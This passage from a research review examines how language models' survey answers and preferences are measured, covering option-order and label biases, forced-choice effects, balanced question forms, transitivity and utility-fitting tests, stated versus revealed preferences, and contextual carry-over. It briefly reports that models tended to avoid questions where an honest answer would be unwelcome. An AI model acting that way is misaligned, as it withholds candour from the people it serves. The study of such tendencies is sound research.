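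*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) shows that a model can agree closely with people on individual questions without reproducing the relationships between their answers. For example, a simulation might get the right share of people who oppose zoos and the right share who oppose circuses, but not show that they are mostly the same people.

None of this shows which proposals the model itself favours, because a model could consistently prefer some of them without knowing enough about Chilean voters to predict their choices.

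The comparison with people can also be unfair to the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer 180 survey questions as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt the researchers had optimised, they were 1.9 times as far. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a country than a model is.

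But a country's figure is an average of many people who disagree, while the model gives one answer. Suppose the average answer is 0.55 in one country and 0.60 in another, on a scale where respondents can choose only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Every citizen of the first country is at least 0.117 from its average, more than twice the distance between the two countries, so a real citizen would also fail this test.

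### Early findings on letters, typing errors and forced choices

In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs*, a summary of the project, reports that the order and labels of the options governed the answers. Models favoured options labelled A, for example. When the researchers randomised the order, the answers moved towards an even split. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, take this to mean that position bias caused much of the apparent difference between models.

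The result is weaker evidence about values than it may seem, because the American Community Survey asks about facts, such as whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. A model without a persona has no such fact to report, so an even split is about as sensible as any other answer. The same model could still answer consistently when asked about an attitude, such as its view of zoos.

Tjuatja and colleagues (2023) compared models with people more directly. They tested nine models with changes to survey questions that were already known to affect human answers. The models generally failed to shift as people do, especially those trained further on human feedback. This failure to simulate people leaves open whether the models had attitudes of their own. More relevant to that question, even models that shifted in the human direction also reacted to changes that have no significant effect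 on people, such as typing errors.

Röttger and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and no neutral answer, to study how forcing a model to pick an option affects its answers. Models answered differently when they were free to decline, and differently again when they wrote open-ended replies. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice and how the statements were phrased.

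*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) accepts that forced choice is a valid concern but disputes the comparison with a spinning arrow. The comparison seems too strong, because a freely spinning arrow would not favour one political side across many questions and tests. A steady lean on a forced-choice test is therefore a real regularity, though it may not carry over to conversations without a forced choice.

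Newer results support this more moderate reading. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked ten models about contested political topics, using the terms favoured by one side or the other. On the six topics it tested in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the terms shifted the models' stance by 0.91 to 0.97 points in multiple-choice answers and by 0.55 to 0.58 in open text. Multiple choice therefore exaggerated the effect, but more than half of it remained in open text. A loaded term also indicates which side the user is on, so some of the shift may come from the models agreeing with the user.

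Whether a model accepts a forced choice can depend on the software that delivers the question. Won and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to settle dilemmas with a single letter. It refused 74 out of 720 times through Anthropic's developer interface, sometimes because one letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation, but never refused through a subscription client. It also stopped refusing through the developer interface when they added a system prompt like those used for AI agents.

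### Larger models and larger tests

Current models are far more capable than those in the early studies, and many can reason before they answer. They are also often steadier, as results from intermediate generations already suggested. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, gave nine models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious values. They made ten kinds of change to the questions and answer options, in over 167,000 simulated interviews. Kreutner and colleagues list the share of responses that were fully robust to each change:

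| Change | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options in reverse order | 50% | 69% | 68% | 8% | 0% |
| "Don't know" option removed | 73% | 76% | 81% | 39% | 11% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped in a word | 76% | 73% | 65% | 31% | 11% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 58% | 60% | 71% | 32% | 13% |
| Question paraphrased | 66% | 55% | 53% | 16% | 2% |

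The smallest model almost never passed, and the two largest usually did. Size explains only part of the difference, since Mistral 7B's answers were more stable when the options were reversed than those of a model ten times as large.

Reversing the options is the cleanest of these tests because it doesn't change any words in the question or the answers. A paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, so a different answer to it is less clearly a fault. All nine models favoured whichever option came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it was last as when it was first.

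*The Generation Gap* (2024) interpreted similar results more favourably. It asked 249 questions from the World Values Survey with eight prompts and got inconsistent answers to 56.3% of the questions. But for 95.5% of them, more than half of the answers fell on one option or those next to it, and the paper treats the average over the prompts as representative. On a four-point scale, a model that answered at random would usually meet that more-than-half threshold, because an inner option and its neighbours cover three of the four possible answers.

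*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested several kinds of question, including items from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test, and found that the effect of changing a prompt depended on the model and the type of question. A model's consistency on one questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to its consistency on another.

Khan and colleagues reversed the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who compared two models using different formats could therefore mistake the effect of the format for a cultural difference.

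The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain because, according to the paper's formula, Khan and colleagues multiplied each format's average by that format's share of the answers before subtracting. This halves the true difference if both formats have the same number of answers, and it produces a difference between equal averages if they don't. The significance tests avoid the problem of unequal numbers because they kept the group sizes fixed, but the comparison with 0.114 does not avoid it.

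They also tested a less direct measure of values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models judged 600 pairs. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating significantly changed its apparent preference on three of the six cultural dimensions, most of all on long-term versus short-term orientation. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach also had significant effects on three dimensions. A hiring manager and an applicant want different things from a letter, so this change may be one that should matter, although Khan and colleagues regard it as trivial.

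The largest of these studies, by Kreutner and colleagues, analysed more than 40 million simulated answers, including the 32 million that Ahnert and colleagues used to compare ways of collecting answers. In a new test with 10.8 million answers, ten models played 7,530 participants in an American survey and rated their feelings towards 16 groups on a scale from 0 to 100. The models answered the questions in separate conversations, in sequence, or all in one message.

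Llama 3.3 70B's average error for individual participants hardly depended on the format, ranging from 17.7 to 18.2 points. The spread of answers within groups of similar participants was about 8% closer to the real spread when all the questions came in one message than when each had its own conversation. Kang's model did best with questions in sequence. But showing a model its other answers exposes it to order effects, so the best format for a simulation may be a poor one for finding out what the model itself favours.

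### Separating a moral judgment from the word "no"

Most of these studies measure how much answers change but don't identify which feature of the question changed them. Huang designed a test that does both. Ten models rated the actions in 20 moral dilemmas and answered yes/no questions about them. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. The whole study included 1.35 million trials.

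Huang asked whether the model approved of that action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it. Let *p*₊ be the probability of endorsing the action when "yes" endorses it, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

lean = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1, and bias = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

If *p*₊ is 0.50 and *p*₋ is 0.90, the lean is 0.40 in favour of the action and the bias is −0.40, towards "no". Huang also swapped the order of "yes" and "no", which separates a bias towards a word from a bias towards a position in the order.

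In the usual order, with "no" printed last, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest bias, at −0.91. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the last option accounted for −0.21. When "no" was printed first, the two preferences opposed each other and the bias was −0.49. Other models preferred the first option, so no single correction would work for every model.

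GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased, at −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict. With reasoning off, the model showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approval or opposition. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this in the yes/no format. Reasoning reduced many of the biases but did not reliably remove them.

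Despite these biases, the models' judgments were fairly consistent. Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the replies. For each model, Huang correlated these stances with the ratings and with the balanced yes/no answers. The median correlation was 0.87. The answers came from separate conversations, and a model in one conversation could not see its answers in another, so something that existed beforehand must have produced this agreement.

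This is good evidence of a latent state, but Huang never changed the stories, which may have been in the models' training data. A correlation across 18 dilemmas also mainly shows that a model ranks them similarly each time. The latent state could even be a procedure that weighs harms and rules from scratch in every conversation.

### What an average over balanced forms can recover

Two cases from Won and colleagues show when averaging over answer labels works. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, 40 times each, and swapped the letters labelling the two options in half of the trials. On one dilemma, Claude Fable 5 chose the same option 93% of the time, changing its letter when the labels were swapped. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, whichever option B labelled, so on average it chose each option exactly 50% of the time.

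Even without the separate results, the 93% shows that Fable 5 mostly chose the same option under both mappings. It chose that option in 37 of 40 answers, so it must have chosen it at least 17 times out of 20 under each mapping. In general, if the average over two forms is *a*, the share in either form is at least 2*a* − 1, so an average above 75% guarantees the same majority answer in both. An average of 50% gives no such guarantee. The model that always picks option A averages 50%, but its majority answer changes with the mapping.

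An invented example with four forms shows what else an average can hide. The figures are the shares of answers that call zoos wrong:

| Question and order of options | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Are zoos wrong?" Yes, No | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| "Are zoos wrong?" No, Yes | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| "Are zoos acceptable?" Yes, No | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| "Are zoos acceptable?" No, Yes | 95% | 100% | 100% |
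| Average | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Model X leans against zoos in every form of the question. It also has a bias of 15 points towards "no" and one of 5 points towards the first option, but both biases cancel out when the forms are averaged. Model Z always answers "no", so its 50% is only the average of two opposite results.

Model Y is harder to interpret. It may lean against zoos strongly enough to overcome either bias alone but not both together. Or it may have no view of zoos and tend to answer "no" when asked whether anything is acceptable, and otherwise to pick the first option. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking the same four questions about public libraries. If the model also answers that libraries are wrong 75% of the time, the apparent lean does not reflect a view of zoos.

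Balanced forms, which ask a question in both directions, cancel a bias only if it is equally strong in each. Suppose a model has no view of zoos and says "yes" half the time when asked whether they are acceptable. When asked whether they are wrong, it says "no" 90% of the time because of the word "wrong". It therefore judges zoos wrong in 50% of answers to the first question and 10% of answers to the second. The average of 30% suggests a favourable attitude that the wording alone has created.

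### False neutrality

An average near the middle can come from a model favoring one answer letter, so it is not reliable evidence of weak preferences. Won and colleagues measured commitment on a scale from 0, for an even split on every dilemma, to 1, for choosing the same option every time. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.06 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.34, which would normally suggest weak preferences. But when the letters assigned to the options were swapped, DeepSeek still mostly gave the same letter on all 18 dilemmas. Opus did so on 11 and scored 0.62 on the other seven.

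A model choosing at random would split 20 answers exactly evenly 17.6% of the time, so it would favour the same letter under both mappings with probability 0.824² / 2, or 34%. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 9 of the 18 dilemmas, which is not clearly more than chance.

With reasoning on, the share of dilemmas on which the letter stayed the same fell to 22% for both DeepSeek and Opus, and their commitment scores rose to 0.63 and 0.64. The models may have had preferences all along that the demand for an immediate letter concealed, or they may have constructed preferences while reasoning. The scores fit either explanation, and Won and colleagues do not treat the results with reasoning as the models' true values.

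Reversing a question can produce false neutrality too. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), seven models each kept their tendency for or against acting under three reversed wordings. Four others mostly answered "no" both when asked whether acting was wise and when asked whether it was unwise, so they looked cautious under one wording and bold under the other. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that replacing a word with its opposite was especially likely to make models answer inconsistently.

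Sometimes the model may misread the reversed question. In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 ethical scenarios. Open-source models endorsed an action 77% of the time when the prompt said that someone should not do it. If a model firmly opposes zoos but misses a "not" in half of the forms, its average will be close to 50%, and averaging will hide a real attitude.

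Giving the same answer when the options are reordered is not enough to show a stable attitude either, because a model can learn to do this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral arguments, which reduced the share of verdicts that changed with option order from 14.3% to 6.6%. Showing arbitrary examples to a model without this training reduced the share to 4.3%. Yet in 44% of cases, the trained model sided with the narrator whichever party told the story, so averaging its verdicts across the two versions would make it look impartial.

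A lean that persists through every change of form may still appear on only one kind of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave the same models 67 policy questions from a Swiss election questionnaire and a set of proposals from Swiss popular votes. The models looked progressive on the questionnaire and centrist on the concrete proposals. Balancing the forms within either set would not remove that difference, because the two sets contain different kinds of questions.

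## Do a model's preferences fit together?

A model can give the same answer to every wording of a question and still make other choices that conflict with it. Decision theorists have standard tests of whether a set of choices fits together, and researchers now apply these tests to language models. The researchers usually offer a model two options at a time and record how often it picks each one.

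### Four tests of consistency

| Test | What it requires | What passing would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | For any two options, the model prefers one or is indifferent | It has some basis for comparing them, though perhaps a different one each time |
| Transitivity | If it prefers a to b and b to c, it prefers a to c | Its choices fit a single ranking |
| Fit to a random-utility model | Each option has a score that varies at random around an average, and the model picks the higher score | One set of scores predicts many choices |
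| Agreement of stated and revealed preference | What it says it prefers matches what it picks | Whatever produces its statements also influences its choices |

Passing these tests is evidence that a model's choices have a common source, but that source may not be an evaluation. If a model always picked the longer of two descriptions, its choices would be transitive, and one score (length) would predict them all. A model that knows the populations of American cities can also rank the cities consistently by population without preferring any of them.

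Completeness is easy to misjudge because a model that chooses each of two options half the time may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. If a model is indifferent between a farm and a museum for a school trip, adding a free lunch at the museum should make it prefer the museum. If it can't compare the two, it may still have no preference.

Random-utility models have a similar weakness. If a language model picks the museum 75% of the time, a random-utility model gives the museum a slightly higher score, which looks like a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues, writing about the people who rate AI answers, point out that such variation can also come from someone with no preference, or from the wording and order of the options. A random-utility model does not distinguish between these cases.

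### A cycle made of consistent orderings

A model can fail transitivity even if every ordering it uses is consistent, as in the earlier example of a model choosing between a zoo (a), a farm (b) and a museum (c). It used three orderings, each a third of the time, with the best option first:

| Ordering | a over b | b over c | c over a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abc | Yes | Yes | No |
| bca | No | Yes | Yes |
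| cab | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Condorcet described this kind of cycle in voting in 1785, and Chawla and colleagues trace it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. No single ordering can put a over b, b over c and c over a, because a would then rank above itself. Each ordering therefore satisfies at most two of the three, and so does the average over any mixture of orderings:

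P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2.

The sum in the example reaches exactly 2. If a model made each of these choices 90% of the time, the sum would be 2.7, which the model could not produce by using the same mixture of orderings for every pair. This check is useful for saturated models because a cycle of near-certain choices has a sum close to 3. In that case, either the pair on offer affects which ordering the model uses, or the model isn't using orderings at all.

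### Utilities fitted to 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues argued that large models have coherent values. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each of 23 models which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the options to cancel out any preference for a letter.

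They then fitted a random-utility model in which the score of each outcome *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if a kayak has a mean of 0.8, a parrot has a mean of 0.2 and both have a standard deviation of 0.6, the model should choose the kayak 76% of the time.

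The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fitted model has only 1,000 adjustable numbers. It predicted larger language models' choices more accurately, including choices the researchers had left out of the fit. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

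This is good evidence that something common to many questions influences the answers. It is weaker evidence of values. The outcomes range from an asteroid disaster to a gift of $500,000, so any model that understands the descriptions and knows which outcomes people usually welcome could rank most of them consistently. Coherence may therefore grow with scale partly because larger models understand the descriptions better.

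The wide range of outcomes also makes the robustness checks easier to pass. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities stayed strongly correlated when the questions were translated, reworded, given typing errors or different option labels, or preceded by long software logs. But the correlation would be high even if outcomes of similar value often swapped ranks, as long as the very good and very bad ones stayed at the top and bottom.

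Mazeika and colleagues also used their method to measure the utilities of simulated politicians. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's and at 0.13 with Donald Trump's. One set of weights can therefore produce very different utilities, so a good fit doesn't show whose preferences the researchers have measured.

The fitted utilities can also conflict with a model's direct answers. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its direct answers may deny such a preference. That conflict would be a failure of coherence. But the ratio can exaggerate the preference, because it also depends on how much the number of lives affects the model's choices. Suppose saving ten people instead of one raises the fitted utility so little that the model prefers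 it only 56% of the time. If the model also prefers one Japanese life to one American life 56% of the time, the method gives a ratio of ten to one.

### Does "always A" mean indifference?

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed as A. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference in forced choices by always answering "A". They also found that averaging over both orders of the options made the fitted utilities predict choices better.

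Averaging cancels the letter's effect, so it would improve the predictions whatever caused the letter preference. A model that slightly preferred the car would also answer "A" both times if its bias towards that letter were stronger than its preference for the car. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money at $3,100. Indifference would be a poor explanation if it kept answering "A" in both orders at $3,100, $3,500 and $4,000, but the amounts in the example are too far apart to test this.

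Won and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.8 also count against a general rule. Once the model could reason, it chose by letter on far fewer dilemmas, so its earlier answers of "B" did not reliably show that it would find the options equal on reflection.

### Making one option better

Philosophers often object that almost any set of choices can fit some utility function. Predicting choices that were left out of the fit partly answers this objection, but those choices involved the same 500 outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences extend to new outcomes. They took 100 of the original outcomes and used a language model to help write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step "ladder". One ladder runs from a person feeling a flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever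 before.

When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The researchers then compared every step with 30 outcomes from outside the ladder, 20 times each. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one, but the win rate rose or stayed level at every step up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. In an example from a slide presentation of the study, MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, the model GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving one alligator. It was less likely to choose the person's happiness when the person was "happy" than when they were only mildly happy.

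The limit on cycles shows why this matters. Let H be a higher step, L a lower one and X the outside outcome. For any mixture of orderings,

P(H over L) + P(L over X) + P(X over H) ≤ 2.

If the model always prefers H to L, the first term is 1, so L cannot beat X more often than H does. If it prefers H to L 97% of the time, L's win rate against X can exceed H's by at most three percentage points. With 20 trials, the smallest dip the researchers could see was five points, which is above that limit. The trials ran at temperature 0, so random sampling should explain few of the dips. Many of them are therefore evidence against a fixed mixture of orderings as well as a single ordering, although the 97.3% is an average and models may have preferred H less consistently at some steps.

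However, a model can fail this test without having cyclical preferences, so the 59.5% doesn't measure how often preferences are cyclical. If H beats X 80% of the time and L beats X 90% of the time, the model fails but still prefers both to X. A model also passes automatically if its win rates are flat. If it always answered "A", the options at every step would win exactly half their comparisons and the model would get a perfect score, though its 50% accuracy within ladders would reveal the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its average win rates were also notably flat.

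| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best with and without reasoning, so coherence on this test doesn't simply rise with size. Reasoning helped five of these six models and made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored only 10.1%, which MINT interprets as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many personas. But the researchers read the base model's probabilities directly, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. A curve that never falls fitted the base model's results slightly better than it fitted the average model's.

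### One noisy ordering or several

Chawla and colleagues looked for several orderings in the choices of seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair of 50 items on four tasks: which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit. The researchers varied the prompt, the order of the two items and the letters that labelled them.

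They first tested a stricter form of transitivity. If a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, then a should beat c at least as often as a beats b, and at least as often as b beats c. Nearly every combination of model and task failed this test by more than sampling error would explain, even when the prompt and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

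Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single noisy ordering can explain such results. That holds if every item's score is equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. For example, three outcomes could have average scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for the first and 0.2 for the others. The first would then beat the second 57% of the time, the second would beat the third 96% of the time, and the first would beat the third only 63% of the time. These choices fail the stricter test even though they come from a single ordering. A full cycle like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices is better evidence against a single ordering, since uneven noise of this kind can't produce one. The typical shortfall beyond what noise predicts also ranged from 0.02 to about 9 percentage points.

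The researchers then fitted a model with up to five orderings, each with its own noise. They calculated the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when one ordering has all the weight and 3 when three share it equally. This number ranged from 1.0 to 4.9.

To test whether the extra orderings were useful, they fitted the mixture to 80% of the pairs and predicted the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for jokes and cities. This is moderate evidence for several orderings on the first two tasks. The fit gave 4.9 effective orderings for OLMo 3 7B on cities, but extra orderings that barely improve predictions may not correspond to anything in the model.

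In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced only one ordering, yet the choices still failed the stricter test. Something other than a mixture of orderings must explain those failures. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish such a mixture from noise that affects related items together, and that they have no independent evidence that the fitted orderings exist inside the models.

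Several orderings don't have to mean several sets of values, either. On the runaway-car task, the human answers split into one ordering that protected vulnerable people (59%), another that protected people of high status (26%) and a smaller third one. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, similar to the first. These orderings look like moral outlooks. But DeepSeek-R1 14B also used several orderings for city populations, and those reflect confusion about a fact. It ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of them and 41st in the most common one.

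### Choices that the model must carry out

Asking a model to choose between a kayak and a parrot has no consequences, since it will receive neither. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues made 20 models start the task they chose, in three experiments:

- A model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with twice as many items. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors.
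- It chose which of two questions to answer. Most questions came from the website Quora, and the researchers wrote others to elicit the kind of text that models produce when free to write anything.
- It chose between two pieces of professional work from different industries and began the one it picked. The researchers cut it off after 300 tokens, without warning.

Models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, even after the researchers accounted for output length. Nearly all liked the free-writing questions best, and all 20 tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. These patterns appeared across tasks and companies, and a preference for certain answer letters can't easily explain them.

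More capable models also had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle frequency on the questions. But position bias contributes to this trend. The researchers randomised the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first one would in effect choose at random and produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. When they excluded the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for the questions. For professional work, it was only −0.25 and not statistically significant.

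Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all 20 models, because choices that form cycles are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour. The filtered results are more useful for finding out whether capable models have more consistent evaluations. They support the idea that they do for questions, but not clearly for professional work.

Making a model do the work its choice involves rules out choices that are only words, but the work doesn't burden the model as it would a person. Wang and colleagues also cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried to use models' preferences as incentives to perform better and found no reliable effect. A model can therefore consistently pick one outcome over another without working harder to get it.

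### Stated values, choices and neutral answers

People sometimes choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, so a model's preferences might also depend on how researchers ask about them. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared two ways of asking 24 models about 16 values. To measure stated preferences, they asked the models to compare values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose actions in 3,000 written dilemmas where the values conflicted. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so these preferences were "revealed" in a weaker sense than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

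When models had to pick a side in both tasks, agreement between the two rankings varied greatly across models. When they could also answer "Equal preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, 48% to 100% of their answers to those questions were neutral, depending on the model. Excluding the neutral answers raised agreement for most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

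This suggests that the neutral answers usually reflected weak preferences. If models had answered neutrally regardless of how strongly they leaned, removing those answers would have discarded strong and weak preferences alike, and agreement should not have improved so much. Forced choice had apparently made models pick a side even when they had little or no preference, which made them look less consistent than they were.

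When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Too few definite answers may have remained to rank the values, so this result doesn't show that the models' stated and revealed preferences conflict. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If 90% of the answers are neutral, only 12 pairs have definite answers, and it takes at least 15 to connect all 16 values in one ranking.

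More capable models tended to be more consistent when they could be neutral only in the abstract questions (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but there was no significant relationship under the other two sets of rules.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. Agreement between the ranking and the model's choices often fell, including for the Claude models. If the ranking had already guided the choices, the reminder should have had little effect, and if the model had merely failed to apply the ranking, agreement should have risen. The drop is therefore evidence that the stated ranking did not determine the choices, although a list of 16 values may also be hard to apply to a dilemma.

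The length of an answer can also matter. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied five families of small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They also wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. The researchers estimated the importance of 301 values twice, once from the choices and once from how early each value appeared in the arguments.

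The two estimates correlated only weakly, and assistant training raised the correlation modestly. Even the rankings from 5 arguments agreed poorly with those from 10 or 20. But noisy measurements can hide agreement, and OLMo 7B's long answers, for example, were inconsistent from one sample to the next. If each ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with a repeat of itself, the two rankings can't be expected to correlate above 0.5 even if they measure the same thing. The order of arguments in an essay may also reflect what reads well. The study is therefore better evidence that short tests predict long answers poorly than that these models have different values in each format.

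### A stored ordering or a regular way of building answers

A model's choices could be coherent because it has stored an ordering, or because it scores each description as it reads it. The ladder experiment suggests that models do the latter for at least some choices. Ajayi and colleagues had just written most of the steps, so the models could hardly have stored verdicts on them, yet the models ranked them almost perfectly. This is partly due to selection, since the researchers kept only ladders that another language model could rank correctly. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results, which suggests that they can work out the value of a combination from its parts.

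Such a procedure amounts to a stable attitude only if it gives the same considerations the same weight each time, and the dips in the ladder experiment suggest that it often doesn't. If a model scored ten minutes of happiness and the life of an alligator separately, then compared the scores, increasing the happiness could never make it less attractive. That could happen if the considerations it weighs depend on which two options are being compared. With reasoning on, models passed the ladder test in 89% of cases about life and species but only 39% of cases about personal freedom. A model may therefore evaluate deaths consistently but construct its view of personal freedom differently for each comparison.

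Neutral answers are just as ambiguous. "Depends" may reflect indifference, a trained refusal to take sides, or the lack of any view. It may also reflect a conditional view, since even someone with firm principles could say that the choice between truthfulness and privacy depends on the case. Researchers can tell some of these apart by changing the options. If the model is indifferent, a slight improvement to one option should lead it to choose that option. A model trained not to take sides should stay neutral even when one option is much better, but might answer if a system prompt allowed it to. A model with a conditional view should give definite and consistent answers once the researcher supplies the missing details. If those answers still change with the wording or the letters labelling the options, the model probably has no view on the matter.

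## What persists in the conversation and inside the model

A model that has just called zoos wrong may go on to oppose aquariums because both answers come from the same evaluation, or because it has read its first answer. To find out what persists, researchers change what the model reads about its earlier answers, and examine and alter its internal calculations.

### Opinions placed before a survey question

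Language models tend to repeat what they have just read, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Researchers call this contextual entrainment. Liu and Chu (2026) measured it for whole sentences in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, using 130 questions from the World Values Survey. Before a question such as "How important is family in your life?", they placed an opinion on a different subject, such as a sentence objecting to immigrants as neighbours. Models then became far more likely to produce that sentence. In the Qwen3 family, its log-probability per token rose by 3.91 for the smallest model and 3.35 for the largest. An increase of 3.35 makes each token about 28 times as probable on average.

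Liu and Chu also checked whether six models stayed on the same side of a question when something came before it. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Text before the question | Supportive answers that stayed supportive | Opposed answers that stayed opposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A supportive answer to a different question | 82.1% | 54.9% |
| An opposed answer to a different question | 73.4% | 63.6% |
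| The model's own earlier answer to this question | 94.4% | 79.1% |

The first two rows show how much an answer depends on the preceding text. After a supportive statement, models gave supportive answers to 82.1% of the questions they had originally supported and 45.1% of those they had opposed. After an opposing statement, the figures were 73.4% and 36.4%. The direction of the statement changed the share of supportive answers by 8.7 percentage points, and the model's original leaning changed it by 37. The models could not see their original answers in these two conditions, so the 37-point difference must come from something that existed before the conversation.

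Some of the difference may not reflect an attitude, because Liu and Chu classified each answer by whether its text was more similar to a supporting or an opposing statement, and for some questions almost any answer may resemble the same statement. The difference rose from 37 points to 73.5 when models saw their original answers, but they did not always repeat them. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B kept only 52.8% of its opposed answers after reading them.

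Larger models repeated the preceding sentence less, but it influenced the rest of their writing more. It made other opinion statements more likely, including opposing ones. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up the topic and style of what they read, which could change an answer without changing the model's evaluation of the issue.

### Three causes of carry-over

Suppose a model says that zoos are wrong because the animals suffer, and later opposes a new aquarium. It may be copying recent text, including the habit of answering negatively. It may be keeping to a stated position because the conversation presents that position as its own. Or writing the first answer may have changed its evaluation, so that animal suffering now has more weight in its other judgments. The three causes predict different results when a researcher edits the conversation:

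| Change | Copying | Keeping to a position | Changed evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute the first answer to someone else | Carry-over remains | Carry-over disappears | Carry-over remains if the reasons are persuasive |
| Delete the verdict but keep the reasons | Carry-over shrinks | Carry-over shrinks | Carry-over remains |
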